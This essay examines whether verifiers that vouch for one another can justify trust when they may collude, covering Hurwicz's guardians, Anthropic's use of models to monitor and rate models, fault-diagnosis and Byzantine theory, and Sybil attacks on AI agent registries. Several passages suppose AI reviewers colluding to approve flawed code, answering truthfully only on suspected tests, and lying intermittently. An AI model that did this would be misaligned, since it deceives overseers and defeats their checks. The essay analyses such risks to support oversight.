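# Whether systems that verify one another can escape circular trust when they may collude

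## What mutual vouching is and why it is circular

In mutual vouching, the only evidence that a group of checkers is trustworthy is their approval of one another. Something like it can arise wherever colleagues inspect colleagues, and it now arises in computing, where one AI model often grades another's work. The arrangement is circular because the checkers' approval is worth something only if they are trustworthy, and the evidence that they are trustworthy is more of their approval.

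Suppose a company has an AI model write a program to handle payments, and asks three other models, A, B and C, to review it. All three approve the program. The company wants to know whether the reviewers are reliable, but no employee has time to check, so it asks the reviewers themselves. A certifies B and C as reliable, B certifies A and C, and C certifies A and B. The company now has nine approvals, three of the program and six of the reviewers.

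Suppose a company asks three reviewers to check a program and certify one another, and it receives nine approvals, three for the program and six for the reviewers. If the reviewers are honest and competent and the program is sound, each approves the program because it works and certifies the other two because they are reliable. If the reviewers are colluding to get a flawed program accepted, each approves it despite the flaw and certifies the other two because the plan needs their votes. Both trios would always produce the same nine approvals, so if the company thought beforehand that an honest trio with a sound program was four times as likely as a colluding trio with a flawed one, it should still think so afterwards.

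The approvals do show that either all three reviewers deserve trust or none does, because a competent, honest reviewer would have refused to certify a dishonest colleague. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help the company tell which is true. If it asked each reviewer to confirm that the others' certificates were sincere, a trustworthy trio and an untrustworthy one would both confirm it. A symmetry argument extends this to any set of questions the company might ask them.

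A *component* is any part of a system that can check other parts and be checked by them, such as a circuit, a program, an AI model or a person. A component acts as a *verifier* when it reports whether another component, or that component's output, is sound. It *vouches* for another verifier when it reports that the other verifier is reliable. The *principal* is the person or body that relies on these reports and cannot check everything itself, in this case the company.

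*Collusion* means that verifiers act together to give reports that mislead the principal. They may do this by agreement, or without communicating, because each predicts what the others will do. If A, B and C each leave the flaw out of their reviews because they expect the others to leave it out too, they are colluding. *Correlated error* means that verifiers fail on the same cases without intending to. For example, A, B and C might all have learned to program from the same collection of code, which mishandles currencies without decimal places, such as the yen. All three would then approve the faulty routine in good faith because it looks like every such routine they have seen.

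A shared blind spot and collusion both leave the company with a bad program and nine approvals, but they call for different remedies. A few test payments in yen would expose a shared blind spot, because it doesn't change when the company looks for it. Colluders can respond to the search by reporting truthfully on anything they take to be a test and filing the false report only on the program that matters.

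An *outside premise* is a fact or assumption about the verifiers that a scheme relies on and that does not come from the verifiers' own reports. Suppose the company has independent grounds for believing that at least one of the three reviewers is honest and competent, without knowing which. If that reviewer is A, then A's approvals are true, so the program is sound and B and C are reliable. The same reasoning applies if the honest reviewer is B or C. Together with the nine approvals, this modest premise is enough to establish that the program is sound and all three reviewers are reliable. That conclusion depends on the company's grounds for the premise, which cannot come from the reviewers' reports.

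### Who guards the guards

The problem is much older than computers. The Roman satirist Juvenal, writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards themselves. Some five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had agreed with Socrates that "it would be absurd that a guardian should need a guard". The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted this passage with Juvenal's cynicism in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Hurwicz shared the prize for mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people pursuing their own interests to produce a desired result.

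Hurwicz argued that rules do not enforce themselves. Some economists hold that a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by departing alone, needs no policing. According to Hurwicz, this is true only if players confine themselves to the moves that the rules allow. In what he called the true game, players also consider illegal moves, and enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. He also noted that defenders of the self-enforcing view assume collusion is infeasible, since the theory deals with players who act separately. The designer of a verification scheme can make the same mistake by proving that honesty is each verifier's best move in a game that leaves out private signals and side deals.

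If every guard needs a guard, the chain can go on forever, close into a loop, or stop at someone the principal trusts for other reasons. Hurwicz discussed all three possibilities.

He discussed the endless chain only briefly, remarking that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available", which seems to preclude enforcement. Letting one guardian watch several others reduces the number required, but the capacity for guarding may still run out. AI models face the same problem, because each added layer of checking takes more computation, and the top layer remains unchecked wherever the principal stops adding layers.

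Hurwicz imagined three guards watching one another in a loop. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This leaves nobody unwatched and keeps the chain finite, and it succeeds on the condition that watching "implies being successful in creating truthful behavior". If guard 1 steals the treasure and shares it with the other two, the treasure is gone even though every guard is still watched. Hurwicz also observed in the lecture that a normally law-abiding player may find no advantage in staying within the law when everyone else is acting illegally, which suggests how such collusion could arise. The same loop may therefore help three honest guards keep one another honest or three corrupt guards keep one another corrupt.

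Hurwicz presented the three guards as a special case of a sturdier arrangement that includes voters. If the officials who enforce a law and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors hold elective office, the citizens whom the officials are supposed to protect can act as guardians of the third level. This is also a loop, since the officials guard the citizens and the citizens guard the officials' supervisors. But the citizens have an interest in being protected and the power to vote the supervisors out. Hurwicz assumed free voting, and without it the citizens would be no better placed than guard 3.

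Hurwicz was mostly optimistic about chains of guardians that end. Some end at a physical device. His examples were parking lots that slash the tyres of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit, and a custom of marooning offenders on an island too far from shore to swim back. He ranked such devices as perhaps the least important case. Other chains end at a person. Hurwicz coined the word *intervenor* for a guardian whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who has the power or standing to discourage it in the guardians below. He thought that intervenors were perhaps rare but did exist, and that some judges were among them. In these terms, Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors, while Juvenal's question implies that none are.

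A chain can end even without intervenors, and Hurwicz's example of this is the case closest to collusion among verifiers. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors, so each level had a reason to report that the level below was clean. Asking supervisors further up would have brought the same assurance. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, broke the arrangement with a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption, and Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that they acted from self-interest.

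Hurwicz claimed only a modest answer to Juvenal. He conceded that an endless regress with bad outcomes is logically possible, and concluded that enforcement is nevertheless "not always impossible". He described his evidence as casual empiricism, and he named Prohibition as a law that nobody effectively enforced. His lecture also gives the principal no way to recognise an intervenor by asking the guardians. Every way of ending the regress that Hurwicz described relies on something besides the guardians' word, such as a spike in the road, a judge's character or an official's ambition. These are outside premises, and a principal can be wrong about any of them.

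### Why AI developers face the question now

People cannot read everything AI models produce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at the company as Claude generates more code.

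Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examines every action before an agent takes it, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore see about one transcript in every one or two million through this channel, and the company relies on automated checks for the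 rest.

The same release contains a clear example of models grading models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

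Anthropic says that it used its own models to do the rating. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that the company took a weekly sample of 20 per cent of activity in July and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. So Claude did much of the work, and models from the same company judged how much of it Claude had done. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

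None of this is evidence that the 26 per cent is wrong. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not whether the work is sound, but it has the same structure as the payments case. The figure could have come from accurate raters, from raters that share Claude's misconceptions about what counts as leading a task, or from raters disposed to make the number look small. To the extent that the index rests on the models' ratings, a reader who has only the index cannot tell which.

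Evidence from outside the raters would help, and it is sometimes easy to get. In a separate study of how people use its coding tool, Anthropic had a model sort sessions by type and then compared the labels with telemetry, records that software keeps automatically for every session. Code had changed in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. The telemetry is a useful check on the labels because the model does not write it. The check is limited to what the software records. A log of added and deleted lines can confirm that someone changed the code, but it is much less useful for showing who directed the change.

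For the index and its companion measures, Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This is Hurwicz's chain that stops at someone trusted on other grounds. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff about how fast AI was speeding up its research. METR was studying the speed-up in general, not auditing the index. It concluded that development was running around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish,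 a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid handing competitors a roadmap, and accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. Outsiders therefore have a conclusion from a body with no share in building Claude, which is worth more than another model's rating, but they have to take much of the reasoning on METR's word.

### The question in exact form

A verification scheme consists of a set of verifiers, a rule for who reports on whom, and a rule the principal uses to turn the reports into a decision. Can the reports alone justify trusting the verifiers, and if not, what is the least the scheme must add?

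It is easy to add more than is needed to escape the circularity. A principal who could personally examine every verifier could trust the sound ones and would have little use for the scheme. A company that assumes all three of its reviewers are honest has assumed what it wanted to find out. Assuming that at least two are honest is a weaker premise, and assuming that at least one is honest is weaker still. A weaker premise can be true in more ways, so the principal has a better chance of having real grounds for it.

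## Why the verifiers' reports cannot by themselves show who is honest

Engineers faced the problem of mutual vouching in the 1960s, when digital computers were becoming too complex for people to test part by part. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, proposed having the parts of a computer test one another. They expected the next generation of machines to consist of single chips that nobody could take apart for diagnosis but that could test other chips. Researchers still use their model, now called PMC after their initials, to work out how many faults engineers can locate in a given network, as in *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025).

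In the model, a system has *n* components, which Preparata and colleagues called units. When one unit tests another, it reports the other as sound or faulty. A sound unit always reports correctly, but a faulty unit may give either report, whatever the truth. A principal outside the system collects all the reports and tries to work out which units are faulty.

The model was designed with broken circuits in mind, but its faulty units may report anything, including whatever a group of colluders would agree on. A guarantee that holds in this model therefore also holds against collusion. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model's faults correspond to what computer scientists now call Byzantine errors, in which a component can produce arbitrary output.

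### Two readings that fit every report

Suppose four units all test one another and file these twelve reports:

| Tester | On unit 1 | On unit 2 | On unit 3 | On unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | – | sound | faulty | faulty |
| Unit 2 | sound | – | faulty | faulty |
| Unit 3 | faulty | faulty | – | sound |
| Unit 4 | faulty | faulty | sound | – |

The twelve reports fit three possibilities: only units 1 and 2 are sound, only units 3 and 4 are sound, or all four units are faulty. In either of the first two cases, the faulty pair's reports are all false, which the model allows. No other possibility fits, because if any unit is sound, its reports are true and settle the status of the other three.

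The principal might try asking more questions, choosing each based on earlier answers. This does not help if the faulty pair answers every question as it would if it were the sound pair. Units 1 and 3 then each give the same answers whether they are sound or only pretending to be, so the record of questions and answers is the same whichever pair is faulty. This symmetry argument assumes that the faulty units can keep up the imitation, which is unlikely for a broken circuit but quite possible for a capable AI model. It also assumes that the principal cannot check any answer without relying on a unit.

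A similar deadlock can arise in machine learning. *Aspis* (2021) describes a defence for training runs shared among many computers, some of which may send false results. In one of its examples, two groups of four computers share one member, and the computers within each group agree with one another. One group is honest, but the results do not show which, so the method abandons detection and instead combines the results in a way meant to tolerate some false ones.

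### Why the honest units must be in the majority

Preparata and colleagues showed that a known limit on the number of faulty units can break the deadlock. Suppose the principal knows that at most *t* units are faulty, but not which ones. They proved that the principal can be sure of identifying every faulty unit only if the system has at least 2*t* + 1 units, and that 2*t* + 1 units are enough if every unit tests every other.

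With 2*t* or fewer units, the reports may not be enough to identify the faulty ones. The units could form two groups of at most *t* members each, with every unit approving its own group and condemning the other. As in the four-unit deadlock, either group could be the faulty one without exceeding the limit of *t* faulty units, and the reports would be the same in both cases.

A total of 2*t* + 1 units is enough because at most *t* are faulty, which leaves at least *t* + 1 sound units that all approve one another. The principal can therefore always find a group of at least *t* + 1 units that all approve one another. Any such group must be entirely sound or entirely faulty, because a sound member would not approve a faulty one. The group has more than *t* members, so they cannot all be faulty and must all be sound. They have tested every other unit, so their reports identify all the faulty ones.

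If at most three of seven units are colluding, for instance, the principal looks for four units that all approve one another and believes what they report about the rest. The colluders can form a group of three at most.

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) includes a puzzle that shows how sharp the threshold is. A factory makes a batch of 100 machines that test one another. If exactly 51 work, an inspector who knows this can identify all 51 from the tests. If only 50 work, the other 50 can report every working machine as faulty and every faulty machine as working, and the inspector cannot identify any working machine.

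The theorem covers every set of reports that could arise, including those that colluders would choose to cause trouble. In the payments case, the company needed to assume only that at least one of its three reviewers was honest, because all three agreed. But if A is honest and B and C are colluding, B and C can approve each other and condemn A, while A condemns both of them. The company then cannot tell whether A is honest or B and C are. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993), in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, make the same point about the model in general: the limit describes the worst case, and some sets of reports can reveal the faults even when there are more than *t*. A principal who is able to reject everything the verifiers dispute can therefore manage with a weaker assumption than an honest majority, though one dishonest verifier could then block any program it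 liked.

### Who has to check whom

The number of tests grows quickly when every unit tests every other. Preparata and colleagues showed that at least *t* other units must test each unit. If fewer than *t* units test unit 1, they and unit 1 could all be faulty without exceeding the limit of *t* faulty units. The principal would then have no reliable report on unit 1 and could not classify it. Preparata and colleagues also found an arrangement that meets this minimum, in which 2*t* + 1 units form a circle and each tests the next *t*. This takes half as many tests as having every unit test every other, but 10,001 units with up to 5,000 faulty would still need about 50 million tests.

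A ring in which each unit tests only the next covers every unit with the fewest tests. If every unit approves the next, either none is faulty or all are, because any unit that approves a faulty one must itself be faulty, and so on around the ring. Hurwicz's three guards are in this position.

The principal can learn more from a ring with some disagreement. Take five units in a ring, at most two of them faulty, and suppose that unit 1 approves unit 2, unit 2 approves unit 3, and unit 3 condemns unit 4. If unit 4 were sound, unit 3 would be faulty for condemning it, unit 2 for approving unit 3, and unit 1 for approving unit 2. That would make three faulty units, which exceeds the limit of two, so unit 4 must be faulty. The principal can replace it and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues showed that this step-by-step repair always works if the ring is large enough, but the size required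 grows roughly with the square of the number of possible faults. A ring needs 17 units to handle up to six faults, while 13 units are enough if some extra links are added.

Few real networks come close to having every member check every other. Ahlswede and Aydinian (2007) note in *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* that commercial machines link each processor to only a few others. The same is true of human institutions. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle had in mind government agencies, banks and hospitals that audit one another, and asked what a principal could learn if each member checked only a few others.

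Alon and colleagues' answer depends on who checks whom. In a well-connected network, called an *expander*, every small group of members has many neighbours outside the group, and any two sizeable groups have a link between them. A random network in which everyone has the same moderate number of links is usually an expander. They proved that on such a network, the principal can classify almost every member as honest or corrupt with certainty if honest members outnumber corrupt ones, even by one. The number of links each member needs depends on how small a fraction the principal is willing to leave unclassified, not on the size of the network. Few links are enough because the principal does not have to classify everyone, and a member whose few checkers all happen to be corrupt may remain unclassified.

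In the proof, the principal keeps only the links between members who approve each other, which leaves clusters whose members must all be of the same type. The network is so well connected that nearly all the honest members end up in one cluster. If honest members have a clear majority, that cluster contains more than half the network, so it must be honest. The principal can then use its members' reports to classify nearly everyone else.

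When honest verifiers hold only a bare majority, the colluders may be able to build a rival cluster of almost the same size. Only one of the two clusters can belong to an honest majority that fits all the reports, so it is still possible to identify the right one. But the method for doing so takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Alon and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A principal who wants a quick answer needs a larger honest majority.

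The problem is much worse in poorly connected networks. Suppose 10,000 members form a ring, and each checks the neighbour on either side. Every hundredth member is corrupt, and these 100 members divide the ring into 100 stretches of 99. Everyone in one stretch is also corrupt, which brings the total to 199, about 2 per cent. The 100 dividing members condemn both their neighbours. Everyone else approves the neighbours in their own stretch and condemns the dividing members. The reports would be exactly the same whichever stretch was corrupt, so the principal cannot be certain that any particular member is honest, although 98 per cent of them are. Alon and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in any network that splits into small pieces when a few members are removed, including any large network that can be drawn on paper without links crossing.

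The result concerns what a principal can know for certain. A principal who picked a member of this ring at random would have a 98% chance of finding an honest one, but calculating that chance requires knowing how few members are corrupt, which the principal cannot learn from the reports.

The colluders in this example also condemn one another, because members at the cuts and the corrupt stretch beside them condemn each other. A quarrel between two verifiers therefore doesn't show a principal that at least one of them is honest. Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019), in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, report that their near-optimal strategies for a corrupt party depend on colluders being able to condemn one another.

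Jin and colleagues also asked how much computing power the corrupt party needs. For a given network, they defined a critical number, the fewest members that someone would have to corrupt to stop the principal from identifying even one honest member. If no more than half that many members are corrupt, the principal can find an honest member quickly, without knowing the critical number or how many members are corrupt. But choosing whom to corrupt to prevent this, while staying within any fixed multiple of the critical number, is NP-hard if a conjecture called the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true.

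A principal can take only limited comfort from the hardness result. Jin and colleagues also give a fast method that hides every honest member if the corrupt party can control more members, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The hardness result concerns the worst possible networks, and they concede that real ones may have obvious weak points, such as a few powerful bodies that nobody else can audit. And a party that controls half the members of any network can always produce the deadlock without clever planning.

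### Agreeing on a value is a different problem

People often cite a different threshold, that fewer than a third of the parties may be dishonest. It comes from *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which studies a task now known as Byzantine agreement. Processors with no central principal communicate only by messages between pairs, and each holds a private value, such as the reading on its clock. The honest processors must all arrive at the same list of everyone's values, and the list must be correct for every honest processor. The paper proves that if up to *t* processors may be faulty and messages carry no signatures, this is possible only with at least 3*t* + 1 processors.

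An example with three processors shows why the extra members are needed. A and B are honest and C is faulty. C tells A that its value is 1 and tells B that it is 2. When A and B compare notes, B reports a different number from the one A received, but A cannot tell whether C sent two values or B is misreporting. B has the same difficulty with A. The paper proves that even an unlimited number of further messages would not help. Adding a fourth, honest processor does help, because each honest processor then has three reports of C's value and can take the majority, or a fixed default if all three differ.

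Agreement without signatures needs more members than diagnosis does because a faulty processor can send different messages to different parties. In the PMC model, each report goes to a single principal, so nobody can receive conflicting versions of it. Signatures that a faulty processor cannot forge remove much of the difficulty, since one processor can show another what a third has signed. Pease and colleagues proved that agreement is then possible however many processors are faulty.

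That last result lets verifiers agree on what everyone said without an honest majority, but it does not show them who is honest. If colluding reviewers sign false certificates for one another, the signatures let everyone agree on who signed them, but the certificates are still false. Pease and colleagues noted that their algorithm "need not reveal which processors are faulty". Barborak and colleagues likewise distinguish diagnosis, which identifies faulty processors so that others can avoid them, from Byzantine agreement, which masks their effects. If units 1 to 4 in the earlier deadlock had signed all twelve reports, the principal would be no closer to knowing which pair to believe.

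### Where the limit on faults comes from

The theorem depends on the limit *t*, which the principal cannot learn from the reports. Faulty units may report anything, so any set of reports could have come from a system in which every unit is faulty. The reports therefore cannot show that a majority is honest.

The reports can show that a majority is dishonest. If five units all condemn one another, at most one of them is honest, because two honest units would have approved each other. But the reports can never confirm that a majority is honest, so the principal needs other grounds for assuming it.

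Engineers often have grounds for assuming that most components work. If each of five chips fails independently with a chance of 1 in 100, three or more will be faulty at the same time in only about 1 in 100,000 systems. This calculation doesn't hold if the chips share a design flaw, because all five could then fail together. AI reviewers that run on the same model are more like chips with a shared flaw than independent chips, so assuming that most of the reviewers are honest is hardly a weaker assumption than assuming that the model is honest.

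The model also treats each unit as either sound or faulty. Ahlswede and Aydinian include among its basic conditions that every fault is permanent, and Barborak and colleagues point out that this excludes faults that come and go. An AI verifier that reports honestly on a thousand programs and lies about one payment system has such a fault. Another verifier that examined its past work would find nothing wrong and would honestly certify it.

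### When honest verifiers make mistakes

The PMC model assumes that a sound tester is never wrong. Barborak and colleagues objected that no real test catches every fault, even in a simple processor. Jin and colleagues raised the same problem for human institutions, where many honest auditors may be unable to audit their neighbours accurately. AI verifiers also make mistakes, and judging whether another verifier is trustworthy is harder than judging whether a circuit works.

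Even a low error rate invalidates the proof. Suppose 51 honest verifiers all check one another and each report has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. About 127 of their 2,550 reports will wrongly condemn an honest colleague. The principal was supposed to look for a group of 51 who all approve one another, but that group will almost certainly not exist. A single mistaken approval can also join a corrupt cluster to an honest one.

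Researchers responded by seeking a diagnosis that is very probably right rather than certain. *Diagnosabilities of regular networks* reports that Maheshwari and Hakimi introduced a probabilistic version of the model, and that a later method brought the chance of a correct diagnosis close to one using only slightly more than a fixed number of tests per unit. *Reliable distributed diagnosis for multiprocessor systems with random faults* (1994) gives a method for *n* processors that is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, or 99.9 per cent for 1,000 processors. It also proves that if the number of links falls too far below *n* log *n*, the chance of a correct diagnosis is at most one over the square root of *n*, or about 3 per cent for 1,000 processors.

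The assumption that faults are random is reasonable for hardware but not for colluders. Alweiss (2019), in *Noisy Corruption Detection*, studied the harder case in which corrupt verifiers coordinate and honest ones sometimes err. He assumed that an honest verifier's errors are independent, even when the principal repeats a question, so repetition makes its majority answer more reliable. If an honest verifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time and is asked a question eleven times, the majority of its answers will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Once the principal has repeated every question often enough, the problem reduces to the version that Alon and colleagues solved.

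Alweiss also showed how many questions this requires. When honest members have a clear majority, the number of questions per member need not grow with the network, although his method for interpreting the answers takes exponential time. When their lead is smaller than roughly the square root of *n*, the total number of questions must grow in proportion to *n* log *n*. Honest members sometimes err, and the colluders can force this growth by lying exactly as often as honest members answer correctly. If the principal asks too few questions, everything it hears from or about some members will be noise. These members will outnumber the honest side's lead, so among the rest, the larger of two opposing groups is almost as likely to be corrupt as honest, and the principal's best guess is right only about half the time.

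Probabilistic diagnosis works well against errors that vary each time a verifier checks, but much less well against errors that repeat. A reviewer with the blind spot about yen, for example, will give the wrong verdict on the payments program all eleven times.

Independence between the verifiers matters just as much. If each of the three reviewers in the payments case independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being dishonest, all three are honest with probability 0.729 and all three are dishonest with probability 0.001. Assuming that honest reviewers never misjudge a colleague, their mutual approval rules out a mix of honest and dishonest reviewers and leaves odds of at least 729 to 1 that they are honest. But suppose all three run on one model that has a 1 in 10 chance of being dishonest. The odds then stay at 9 to 1 after the reports, so most of the confidence in the first case came from assuming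 independence.

An honest majority also cannot be assumed if a dishonest party can add as many members as it likes, because its members could then outnumber the honest ones.

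## Counting verifiers when identities can be copied

A principal who relies on an honest majority has to count verifiers, but over a network can count only identities, such as accounts or cryptographic keys. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many. Suppose there are 51 honest verifiers and one dishonest verifier, each with one account. If the dishonest verifier opens 60 more accounts, it has 61 to the honest verifiers' 51. A principal who looks for a majority whose members all approve one another will then find the dishonest verifier's accounts and believe their reports.

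Douceur (2002) introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* and asked how such attacks could be prevented. In his model, parties reach one another only through messages on a shared network. Each honest party presents one identity, and a dishonest party presents as many as it can. Cryptographic keys stop one party from impersonating another, but anyone can make a new key, so two keys may belong to one party. The principal has three possible sources of evidence: an authority it trusts to issue identities, its own tests, and the word of identities it has already accepted.

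### Testing whether two identities are two parties

According to Douceur, two parties can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. The principal could send each identity a different puzzle and allow a minute for the answer. In his example, each identity must find numbers that, when combined with one chosen by the principal and put through a scrambling function, give a result ending in a long run of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking an answer always takes a single step.

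A computational puzzle measures computing power, so a party with 50 times the power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. The principal must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker with one computer can solve the puzzle for one identity after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the principal can ask each identity to hold a large file and keep requesting new excerpts from it. But the file has to fill most of the identity's storage for the test to work, which leaves little room for useful work.

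Vouching makes the problem worse. If the principal accepts any identity that five accepted identities vouch for, five dishonest parties can bring in an unlimited number of fakes. One dishonest party with the resources of six of the weakest members can do the same by passing the test five times and then vouching for the rest. Even an attacker with a single ordinary computer can get multiple identities accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and ten must vouch for each new identity, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten whenever its computer is free, and end up with 100 accepted identities.

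Douceur concluded that tests and vouching work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at once, and each identity needs more parties to vouch for it than there are dishonest parties in the system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. The alternative is a central authority, which some systems depend on without acknowledging it. For example, a system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in the addressing rules can remove its protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certification by an authority or offered no solution. It also noted that Douceur gave no method for an authority to ensure that each party receives only one identity.

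Charging for identities limits how many an attacker can buy. If each identity costs 10 dollars, an attacker must spend 510 dollars to match 51 honest verifiers, so the fee protects a decision only if corrupting it is worth less than that to the attacker.

### Why a reputation rule needs a starting point

A principal can try to find the fakes by studying who vouches for whom. A *reputation rule* turns the record of vouching into a score for each member. The rule is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of vouching, not on who the members are, and *sybilproof* if no member can gain by creating fakes. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule is sybilproof.

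A simple attack shows why. Suppose that A has the highest score in a network of 100 members and D has a low one. D creates 100 fakes and has them vouch for one another in the same pattern as the real network. The fakes form an identical second network, so a symmetric rule must give the fake copy of A the same score as A. D therefore controls a member with the top rank. The attack works against every symmetric rule except one that gives everybody the same score, which would be useless. It relies on the same symmetry as the deadlock between two pairs of units, but here a single dishonest member creates the whole rival group.

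The attack fails if the principal chooses a particular member as a *seed* and measures everyone's reputation from there. D can copy the seed's position in the network, but the copy is not the account that the principal chose. Fakes can then gain reputation only through a chain of vouching that begins at the seed and at some point passes from a real member to a fake. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules, based on paths or flows through the network, are sybilproof.

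A seed alone is not enough, because if the principal accepted everyone connected to it by a chain of vouching, an honest member who mistakenly vouched for one fake would admit every fake connected through it. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing systems. They found that some reputation mechanisms remain open to highly profitable Sybil attacks, and proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

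### Trust as a flow

The principal can limit the damage by giving each vouching link a capacity. Suppose trust flows out from the seed, each link carries at most one unit, and the principal accepts one member for each unit that arrives. If three honest members have each vouched for someone in a ring of fakes, at most three units can enter the ring, so the principal accepts at most three fakes. This limit holds whether the ring has ten members or a thousand, and however many links the fakes add among themselves, because those links bring no new trust into the ring.

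The principal still has to admit enough honest members. A seed with ten outgoing links of capacity one can admit only ten members, so practical schemes allow more trust to flow near the seed. Advogato, a website for free-software developers, used a trust metric in which each member's capacity shrank with distance from the seed. The metric was guaranteed to accept no more fakes than the total capacity of the honest members who had vouched for them. A careless member close to the seed could therefore do more harm than one at the edge.

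SybilGuard (2006) relies on the same bottleneck but uses random routes through the network. A route that starts at an honest member seldom crosses into the ring if few links lead there. Each link is a trust relationship established by people, and SybilGuard assumes that an attacker can create many identities but few such relationships. Up to a constant factor, it accepts at most √*n* log *n* fakes for each link into the ring, where *n* is the number of honest members. Its successor SybilLimit reduced this to log *n*. Another successor, SumUp, applies flow to voting. The number of links into the ring limits the number of bogus votes, and an attacker who keeps casting them loses influence.

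Such a limit can supply *t*, the cap on faulty members that diagnosis needs, if the members outside the ring are sound. But the principal cannot learn from the vouching record how many links lead into the ring, because the record does not show where the ring begins. The principal also needs a reason from outside the record to trust the seed.

SybilGuard and SybilLimit also assume that honest members are well connected to one another. In effect, they identify the closely knit community around a trusted member, so an honest newcomer with only one or two links to it may look much like a fake. And if honest members vouch freely for strangers, a colluding ring can collect a thousand links and receive a thousand units of trust.

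### Counting AI agents

Anyone who can run one copy of an AI model can run a thousand by paying for the computation. A thousand approvals may therefore come from one party with a thousand accounts, or from a thousand separate owners who all rent the same model. The first case is a Sybil attack. In the second, a perfect check of the owners' identities would reveal nothing wrong, yet the approvals could still amount to one opinion, even if the copies don't try to cooperate.

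The best-documented attempt to give AI agents identities and reputations is a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients, and one for independent checks of agents' work. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised its client in advance to leave feedback. The designers conceded in a later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, that Sybil attacks "are still possible" despite this step. They expected other developers to build systems that rate the reviewers, but those systems would also need to be checked.

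The registration file in that text gives an agent's name, description and contact points. It has no field for the model the agent runs on, so a principal who consults the registry cannot tell whether a thousand agents run on different models or on copies of the same one.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a working service. Many registrations were near-duplicates. The 98,702 agents with usable descriptions had only 14,530 distinct texts among them, and the 50 most common texts covered 77 per cent of these agents.

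The version in use lets anyone review an agent except its registered owner and operators. An owner can evade this rule by opening a new account. To look for such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and grouped reviewers with the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
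| Reviewers in a shared-funding group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from those groups | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

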